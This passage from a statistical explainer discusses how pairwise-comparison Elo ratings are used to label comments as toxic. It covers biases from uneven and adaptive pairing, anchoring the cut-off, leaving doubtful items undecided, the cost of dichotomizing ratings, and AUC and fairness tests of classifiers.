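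In the circle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, equal sampling gives all three comments a rating of zero. Suppose judges compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. Out of every 11 comparisons, A now wins 7.3, because most of them are against the opponent it usually beats. B wins only 3.7 out of 11, and C still wins half. With unlimited answers, the batch fit gives:

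| Pair compared ten times as often | A | B | C | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| A and B | +62 | −62 | 0 | A |
| B and C | 0 | +62 | −62 | B |
| C and A | −62 | 0 | +62 | C |

The judges' opinions are the same in every row, but any of the three comments can be the only one labelled toxic, depending on which pair the researcher showed most often.

Uneven sampling can change the labels even when the judgements don't form a circle. In the earlier pool of two insults and two threats, most judges found insult B more toxic than threat C, but equal sampling put B at −65 and C at +65, because each was also compared with a close variant of itself. If judges compare insults with threats ten times as often as they compare the two insults or the two threats, the batch fit gives A +32, B +3, C −3 and D −32. B is now labelled "toxic" and C is not, which agrees with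 the majority.

A researcher can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the answers. If each answer about A and B in the circle counts for a tenth, the ratings return to zero. When every pair has equal total weight, each comment's rating reflects how it does against the whole pool. But this also increases the influence of pairs with few answers, whose results are the least certain, and it can't make up for missing comparisons.

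### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Some projects sample unevenly on purpose. In *adaptive pairing*, a program uses the results so far to choose the next pair, usually two items with similar ratings, because these comparisons provide the most information. Comparing a death threat with a thank-you note, for example, gives the researcher almost no new information.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that used ACJ to assess about 350 portfolios of schoolchildren's design work. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the program estimated ratings after every round and looked for pairs about 116 Elo points apart, where the favourite should win two times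 in three. Such a pair gives about 90% as much information as an evenly matched one, and the judges could still tell the two portfolios apart. After 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, the project reported a reliability of 0.95.

Other projects reported similar reliabilities. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012, *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of 0.97. If that figure were right, a cut-off at zero would mislabel only about 6% of the essays.

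### How coin tosses can look reliable

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulation to test the reliability figures from adaptive pairing. They found that it could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data, for which every label would also be random.

The inflation comes from matching lucky items with other lucky items. Suppose a comment wins three of four comparisons decided by coin toss. If its opponents are rated zero, the batch fit gives it +191. Under adaptive pairing, its opponents have probably been lucky too. If they are rated +191, the same record gives the comment +382, and its rating then raises the ratings of the comments it meets next. Unlucky comments lower each other's ratings in the same way. Pairing closely rated comments also gives small standard errors, which combine with the exaggerated spread to produce a high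 reliability.

The running update is less prone to this over a few rounds, because K limits each step. At K = 32, four lucky wins in a row take a comment from 0 to +64 if each opponent's rating matches its own at the time, and to about +60 if every opponent is rated zero.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real judgements of 150 English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every pair in a subset of 20 essays, which removes the effect of choosing pairs, reliability fell to 0.82. A separate exercise with random pairs gave 0.70. If labels are assigned by a cut-off at zero, these reliabilities imply that about 6%, 14% and 18% of them are wrong.

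The 0.82 is still higher than the 0.70, so adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain in reliability. But the ratings from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these essays and found that much depends on the penalty in the batch fit. Converted into Elo points, the standard deviations of the ratings were:

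| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 799 | no finite solution | 264 |
| Win counts shrunk by up to 0.3 | 653 | 271 | 252 |
| Quarter of a win and of a loss against an average item | 450 | 271 | 248 |
| 0.3 of a win and of a loss, spread over all other items | 332 | 229 | 233 |
| 0.5 of a win and of a loss, spread over all other items | 248 | 200 | 215 |

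The combined data, with about 31 comparisons per essay, give the best estimate of the true spread. With adaptive pairs alone, the most common penalty in educational assessment makes the spread more than twice as large as it should be. This penalty shrinks each essay's win count according to its share of wins, but adaptive pairing pushes every essay's share towards a half, so even very strong essays get little correction. Spreading extra wins and losses across all the other essays works better because it pulls back any essay that is far from the rest of the pool, whatever its record.

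Hamilton and Tawn also propose correcting the bias by simulation. The researcher treats the first set of ratings as the truth, simulates all the comparisons many times with the same pairing rule, and refits the ratings each time. If a comment first rated +300 averages +420 in the simulations, the procedure has added about 120 points, and the corrected rating is +180. In their tests, this removed nearly all the bias. The correction works only if the researcher knows the exact pairing rule, which was not available for the real essays.

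Adaptive pairing stretches ratings unevenly. An unbeaten comment's rating can move much further than the others and pull the pool's mean with it, which is enough to change labels in a lopsided pool. If every rating were stretched by the same factor, no comment would cross zero, and the only harm would be false confidence in the labels.

### The case for turning adaptivity down

Kimbell accepts that the original program inflated reliability. Its developers had themselves found a clear warning sign when two teams judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the ratings agreed no better than the rankings, about 28% of labels would differ between the teams, compared with 10% at a correlation of 0.95. In two studies of mathematics work, however, the teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to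 the reported reliability of about 0.9.

Kimbell proposes controlling adaptivity instead of abandoning it. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, two researchers who worked on the program, simulated exercises with 100 items and recommended a minimum gap between paired items of 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds units, or about 260 to 430 Elo points. They advised against trusting the reliability figure before 15 rounds with the smaller gap, or 12 with the larger one. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but also asked "is adaptivity worth it?" Random pairs are slower but safe. Kimbell replies that the degree of adaptivity can be adjusted.

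The arithmetic supports Bramley's doubt. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1.9 units, or about 330 Elo points, which Bramley considers realistic. Compared with random pairs, perfectly matched pairs would then carry about twice as much information, pairs exactly 1.5 units apart only about 20% more, and pairs 2.5 units apart little more than half as much. A gap wide enough to control the inflation therefore removes most of the efficiency that was the reason for adaptive pairing.

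### Newer pairing rules

Researchers have kept looking for efficient ways to choose pairs, partly because human judgements for training AI models are expensive to collect. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023), an earlier study of images and video, replayed existing judgements and found that adaptive methods typically reached a correlation above 0.9 with the full results from only 10% of the comparisons. A correlation of 0.9 would be good enough for many rankings, but with a zero cut-off, about 14% of labels would differ from those based on the full results.

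Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report a much larger saving in a simulation with 100 items. Their best method matches items in a Swiss tournament but chooses pairs by expected information. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Closer pairs can't explain the whole saving, because under the standard Elo formula even perfect matching should save at most about a third of the comparisons when true ratings are spread as in their simulation. Their Bradley–Terry fit was probably weak, since simple win counts over all possible pairs beat it until it had about 20,000 comparisons.

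They also note that ordinary Swiss tournaments sort out the best and worst items but leave the middle "a little more clouded", and the middle is where a zero cut-off separates the two labels. The researcher must also wait for each round's results before choosing the next pairs, while random pairs can all go out to judges in advance.

The best rule for choosing pairs also depends on how much random error the judges make. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated judges with different amounts of error. When errors were low or moderate, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the order best. At the highest error levels, choosing pairs expected to separate the items' estimated strengths worked better. With moderate errors, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices had little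 effect on the ranking. Their proof that the ratings converge on the true values requires the program to keep picking some pairs at random throughout.

They also propose a new reliability measure, which compares the spread of the estimated strengths with the remaining uncertainty about them. In their simulations, it rose with accuracy. But a researcher who chooses pairs to raise a measure of separation needs other evidence that the separation is real.

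One way to check for distortion is to repeat the rating procedure with a simulated judge whose opinions are known. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* did this for its adaptively paired Elo ratings at K = 32, rating single acts first and then people described by two acts. The simulated judge valued each person at the sum of the two acts' values, so a person's rating should have risen one point for every point in the sum of the two acts' ratings. It rose by 0.973 points on average. The result is reassuring for comparisons between the two sets of ratings, but it would not reveal a distortion that affected both equally.

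### Unequal sampling on a public leaderboard

Uneven sampling also occurs in very large projects such as Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues collected a sample of its comparisons from January to March 2025. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the comparisons in a single day, while the maximum for models from the company Reka was 3.3%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

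The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Dropping models can affect how the remaining ones rank. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Users started with mostly the first kind and then moved to the second. If D retired halfway through, its old losses to B stayed in the data with no new wins to balance them. The batch fit then ranked the models in a different order. The same could happen to comments if early judges cared mostly about rude words and later ones about threats, and some comments appeared only in the early comparisons.

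The operator, now called Arena, disputed several of the criticisms but confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to give users a better experience. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promises a public list of retired models and says that the site reweights votes so that scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling rates.

Reweighting is the right remedy for pairs that appear too often, as in the circle example. The promise is too broad because reweighting cannot correct for pairs that never appear, and the policy itself creates some of these. Every comparison must include at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never compared with each other, and a retired model is never compared with its successors. For those pairs, the scores still depend on the assumption that log-odds add up. Reweighting also cannot make the rating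 of a model with 1,000 votes as precise as that of a model with 50,000.

### What a sampling plan should report

For 1,000 comments, a sound plan might use 20 rounds of 500 random pairs, with every comment appearing once in each round. If the researcher instead drew all 10,000 pairs at random without rounds, about 11 comments would appear ten times or fewer.

The researcher should report the smallest, median and largest number of comparisons per comment, and set a minimum in advance. A comment below the minimum should get "not enough data" instead of a label. If the comments came in batches, readers also need the number of comparisons between batches, because the total can be large even when few comparisons link the batches. If some pairs appeared more often than others, the researcher should fit the ratings with and without equal weights for the pairs and report how many labels change.

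A study that uses adaptive pairing should report the exact pairing rule, including the number of initial random rounds and any minimum gap between paired comments. Hamilton and Tawn's correction requires this information, and they also ask researchers to publish their code and anonymised comparisons. The reliability figure should come from a second panel that judges the same comments independently, or from a set of random pairs kept separate from the adaptive ones. Each published judgement should include the judge's code, the two comments and the time, so that others can count how often each comment appeared and see which comments it was compared with.

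## Alternatives to a cut-off at zero

Careful sampling makes the ratings more accurate, but zero is still only the average of the pool. A researcher who doesn't want to rely on that average can set the cut-off using evidence from outside the pool, leave doubtful comments unlabelled, or use the ratings without splitting them into two classes.

### Anchored Elo

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ties Elo ratings to scores that experts gave to single items. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers then built a scale for each category and quality:

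1. They chose three to six anchors, which were paintings at score levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts had disagreed least.
2. They gave each level a target rating, with 400 points between neighbouring levels.
3. They started every painting at 1500 and ran the usual Elo update through all the comparisons. K was 32, or 6 if the pair included an anchor.
4. After each pass, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back to its target. An anchor with a target of 1900 that had slipped to 1800 would return to 1815.
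5. They made 150 passes with a slowly shrinking K, then converted the ratings to the 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

The pull in step 4 changes the total number of points, so the anchors can determine the pool's average. If a researcher used comments of known toxicity as anchors, every note in a pool of thank-you notes could fall below the cut-off.

The comparisons gave more stable results than the single scores. When the researchers removed one expert, on average 8.6 of the top ten paintings stayed in the top ten with comparisons, and 7.1 with scores. The experts' individual rankings also agreed more closely with comparisons, at 0.795 against 0.697 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But comparing took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and scoring took seven. For each quality, an expert made 612 comparisons and gave 50 scores, so some of the extra stability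 probably comes from the extra work.

To test the anchors, the researchers also fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without. The anchors themselves produce some of this agreement, because they pull the same paintings towards the same targets in both methods.

### How exam boards carry over a grade boundary

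Exam boards need a similar link between pools, because the mark that earned a grade last year may be too high if this year's paper is harder. Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, suggest using scripts from earlier exams to anchor a new scale made from comparisons. The judges' personal standards cancel out in paired comparisons, but the method can take a lot of time and money.

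Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, tested a less demanding method called "simplified pairs". They split a 100-mark mathematics exam into two 50-mark halves. The same 16,345 pupils had taken both halves and averaged 5.0 marks less on the second, so the researchers knew how much harder it was. Six experienced markers each compared 50 pairs of scripts, one from each half with the marks hidden, and chose the better script in each pair.

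The researchers then fitted a logistic curve relating the chance that a judge chose the second-half script to the difference in marks. The curve crossed 50% where that script had 3.4 fewer marks, so the judges treated the second half as 3.4 marks harder. The 95% interval, from 2.4 to 4.3, did not include the true value. If the pass mark on the first half were 30, the judges' estimate would put the equivalent pass mark on the second half at about 27 instead of 25, and some pupils would fail as a result. Benton and colleagues expect that even with more judges or scripts, the estimate would differ slightly from the one based on pupils' marks.

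The exercise took only about 21 hours of judging, based on the markers' median times. A researcher could do the same with comments by comparing new comments with some from a pool that already has a trusted cut-off. But this method only carries an existing cut-off over to a new pool, so someone must already have set the first one.

### A competitor with a fixed rating

Researchers can also set the scale's zero at the rating of a competitor with a clear meaning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small AI agents to reach coloured shapes in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. When an agent reached neither within 200 steps, they counted this as a win for a competitor called "no goal".

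Suppose an agent reaches object A in 60 attempts, object B in 30 and neither in 10. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three pairwise results: A beats B 67% of the time, A beats "no goal" 86% of the time, and B beats "no goal" 75% of the time. After fitting the Elo scores, Brown and Young shifted them all so that "no goal" was at zero. A positive score then means that, under the fitted model, the agent should reach the object more often than it reaches nothing, whatever other objects are in the pool. A low score could still mean either that the agent ignores the object or that it gets lost on the way there.

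Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used human work as the reference. They collected 240 freelance projects, each with the work a professional had delivered, and asked AI agents to do the same projects. Evaluators compared different agents' work and judged whether each piece was at least as good as the professional's. If it was, the researchers counted it as a win or tie against a human competitor, whose rating they set at 1,000.

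In October 2025, the agents, which newer models have since replaced, had ratings from 411 to 509. Manus had the 509 rating, so under the standard Elo formula it should match or beat the human anchor about 5.6% of the time. It did so on 2.5% of projects. A single rating may not be able to reproduce both an agent's results against other agents and its results against people.

### The question that anchors bring back

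The human baseline depends on whether "a reasonable client" would accept the work, which is an absolute judgement like "is this comment toxic?" Anchors based on scores depend on such judgements too. The painting experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The panels saw different paintings, which may explain some of that range, but some experts are probably stricter than others. Researchers had turned to comparisons to avoid such differences in strictness.

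For a pool of comments, a small set of direct votes would be enough to set the cut-off. The researcher asks people whether comments at various ratings are toxic, fits a logistic curve to their answers, and puts the cut-off at the rating where the curve reaches 50% yes. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points and voters vary as much as in the standard simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues. By a rough calculation, 200 votes from 200 different people on comments near the cut-off would locate it with a standard error of about 13 points. If 20 people gave ten votes each, the standard error would be about 25 points, because each person's ten votes would share the same personal threshold.

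The line still depends on who votes. If someone who votes the same way as Carla replaces Ana in the opening example, the line moves up past comment D, which loses its "toxic" label just as it did under direct votes.

Anchoring makes the disagreement easier to manage. Separate votes on each comment can put comments in the wrong order, but with ratings and a single cut-off, a strict group of voters moves the cut-off for all comments without changing their order. If the researcher publishes the ratings, someone who disagrees with the cut-off can move it.

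### Leaving doubtful comments undecided

A researcher can also label only the comments whose ratings are clearly above or below the line. This requires an interval for each rating, which the researcher can get by resampling the judges, a method known as the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw as many judges as there are in the panel, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
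2. Fit a new set of ratings to the comparisons made by the judges drawn.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each comment's ratings as its interval.
4. Label the comment "toxic" if the whole interval is above the line, "not toxic" if it is all below, and "undecided" otherwise.

Resampling single answers instead of judges would make the intervals too narrow, because answers from the same judge are not independent.

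The price is the number of comments without a label. With the bell curves behind the earlier mislabelling formula and a cut-off at zero, a pool of 1,000 comments would divide like this:

| Reliability | Undecided | Labelled | Wrong labels among these | Wrong labels if every comment gets one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 619 | 381 | about 4 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 465 | 535 | about 2 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 339 | 661 | about 2 | 72 |

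At a reliability of 0.8, which many researchers would accept, well over half the comments get no label. An 80% interval would reduce the undecided comments from 619 to about 433 but raise the number of wrong labels from 4 to about 18.

Resampling also gives false confidence about comments with few comparisons. If a comment won all four of its comparisons, each with a different judge, its rating will stay above zero in nearly every resample. But a comment of exactly average toxicity would win all four against average opponents 6% of the time, and lose all four equally often. It would get a confident label about one time in eight, when a 95% interval should allow only one in twenty. This is another reason to set a minimum number of comparisons per comment.

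The intervals cover only random error, not a bias that the judges share or a line in the wrong place.

### Testing classifiers on the easy comments

The undecided comments tend to be the hard ones, so leaving them out of a test makes classifiers look better than they are. Suppose the reliability is 0.8, and one classifier is right on 99% of the labelled comments and 60% of the undecided ones, while another is right on 97% and 75%. The first scores higher on the test, but the second is better over the whole pool, by 83% to 75%. The media-bias dataset that Haak and Schaer used has this problem, because it leaves out disputed sentences.

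Psychologists sometimes study only people with very high or very low scores, which makes a relationship easier to detect. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) warn that this also affects the apparent size of the relationship and the reliability of the measurements. Similarly, if a classifier's scores correlate at 0.30 with the ratings in the whole pool of comments, they would correlate at about 0.43 among the 381 labelled ones.

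The researcher should tell developers how many comments are undecided, and can publish the ratings and intervals for those comments so that developers can at least check whether a classifier gives them scores near the middle.

### What splitting a scale throws away

If nobody needs a binary label, the researcher can keep the ratings as they are. A cut-off at zero gives a comment rated +3 the same label as one rated +400 and the opposite label to one rated −3.

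Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much splitting a normally distributed variable into two groups weakens its correlation with another variable. The calculation applies to Elo ratings if they follow a bell curve, and the other variable could be a classifier's scores.

1. Rescale the ratings, *X*, and the classifier's scores, *Y*, so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
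2. Replace each rating with a label, *D*, which is +1 above the mean and −1 below it. *D* also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its correlation with *Y* is the average of *D* × *Y*.
3. For a given rating, the average value of *Y* is *rX*. The average of *D* × *Y* is therefore *r* times the average of *D* × *X*.
4. *D* × *X* is the distance of the rating from zero, whatever its sign. For a bell curve, the average distance is √(2/π), or 0.798.

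Replacing the ratings with labels cut at the mean lowers a correlation of *r* to about 0.80*r*, so 0.50 becomes 0.40. Cohen found that in typical studies, this reduces the chance of detecting a relationship as much as discarding 38% of the cases. The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the mean, and at one standard deviation it is like discarding 55% of the cases. A cut-off that matches what people call "toxic" may therefore lose more information than a cut-off at zero.

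Splitting the classifier's scores as well weakens the correlation further. Cohen multiplies by 0.80 twice, which gives 0.64*r*. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the exact formula for two splits at the mean:

2 × arcsin(*r*) / π

The two answers are nearly the same for weak correlations, but a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.71 rather than 0.57. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues with 50 simulated cases, a statistically significant correlation of 0.30 fell to 0.21 after one split and 0.06 after two, and neither was significant.

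MacCallum and colleagues accept that a split could be justified if there really are two kinds of case and the differences within each kind are only error.

### Two measures that need no line

The simplest way to test a classifier against unsplit ratings is *rank correlation*. The researcher ranks the comments by Elo rating and by the classifier's score, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Errors in the ratings limit the result, so at a reliability of 0.8, even a classifier whose scores matched the true ratings exactly would reach only about 0.89.

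Rank correlation can't show whether a classifier's own cut-off is in a sensible place. A classifier that gives thank-you notes a 90% chance of being toxic and death threats a 99% chance can have a perfect rank correlation with the Elo ratings, although it would flag every comment on the site.

The researcher can also skip the ratings and use the raw comparisons, counting how often the classifier gives the higher score to the comment that the judge picked. Then K, the order of comparisons and the penalty on extreme strengths have no effect, and the judgements don't have to fit on one scale. Brown and Young checked their Elo scores in a similar way. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the object with the higher score was the one that an agent reached more often.

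Since judges disagree, this measure has a ceiling too. If, in every pair, 75% of judges would pick the same comment, no classifier can agree with more than 75% of the answers on average. A second human judge would agree with only 62.5%, so a classifier that scores 70% does better than a second judge would. The score also depends on how the pairs are chosen. Adaptive pairing lowers it by selecting closely matched comments, whereas random pairs include many easy ones.

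### The area under the ROC curve

A researcher with some trusted labels can test the ratings at every possible cut-off. The *ROC curve* plots the share of toxic comments that each cut-off correctly flags against the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) is the measure of separation described earlier. It is 0.5 for uninformative ratings and 1 for perfect separation.

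Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, used this to evaluate two small language models from 2024. In one dataset, CoLA, linguists' labels show which sentences are grammatically acceptable. In the other, CliniFact, labels show whether a paper's abstract supports a claim from a clinical trial. The researchers first asked the models about one item at a time. They then had the models compare pairs, computed Elo ratings with K at 32, and used the existing labels to find the AUC and the best cut-off:

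| Model and dataset | F1 from direct questions | F1 from ratings at the best cut-off | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CoLA | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o mini, CoLA | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CliniFact | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini, CliniFact | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

The ratings had a higher F1 than the direct questions every time, but the test favoured them. Yoon and colleagues chose both the cut-off and the best round of the tournament using the same labels that they used for scoring, whereas the direct questions were not tuned this way. Llama's large gain on CoLA is also less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that about 69% of the sentences are acceptable, so labelling every sentence acceptable would have given an F1 of about 0.82.

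The results show why the position of the cut-off matters. Only about 26% of the items in CliniFact are positive. If a cut-off at the starting rating had labelled half the items positive, even a perfect ranking would have had an F1 of only 0.69. GPT-4o mini's imperfect ranking reached an F1 of 0.753 with a better cut-off.

The method needed 10 to 20 rounds before the AUC levelled off, and the model had to read every item once per round. The method also needs outside labels. If those labels came from a cut-off at zero, the AUC would only measure how well a classifier separates comments above the pool's average from those below it. A small sample of expert labels can be enough. With 50 toxic and 50 harmless comments, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03.

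### Testing fairness without labels

*Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to test whether a classifier treats groups equally. The usual standard, *separation*, means that a classifier catches the same share of toxic comments in each group and clears the same share of harmless ones. Checking this normally requires a label for every comment.

Xi and colleagues instead measure how often a classifier correctly orders pairs in which one comment is more toxic than the other. For yes-or-no labels, this rate is the share of toxic comments it catches in the more toxic comment's group, multiplied by the share of harmless comments it clears in the other comment's group. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments in both groups, but clears 70% of ordinary harmless comments and only 50% of those that mention a minority. It orders a pair correctly 56% of the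 time when the harmless comment is ordinary, and 40% of the time when it mentions the minority. They prove that these rates are equal for every combination of groups exactly when the classifier meets the usual standard.

Their test needs about twice as many pairs as the usual test needs labelled items, because half of all random pairs contain two items of the same class when the classes are equally common. In simulations with three unfair classifiers, the usual test with 1,000 labels detected the unfairness 48%, 79% and 79% of the time, and their test with 2,000 pairs detected it 50%, 73% and 82% of the time. On a real credit dataset, the two tests differed more, detecting unfairness by age in 84% and 68% of runs.

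Xi and colleagues derived the comparisons in these experiments from existing labels instead of asking people to make them. Human judges can also say which of two harmless comments is ruder, and the proof for yes-or-no labels doesn't cover such answers. If the judges think mentioning a minority makes a comment more toxic, a classifier with the same prejudice can pass the test.
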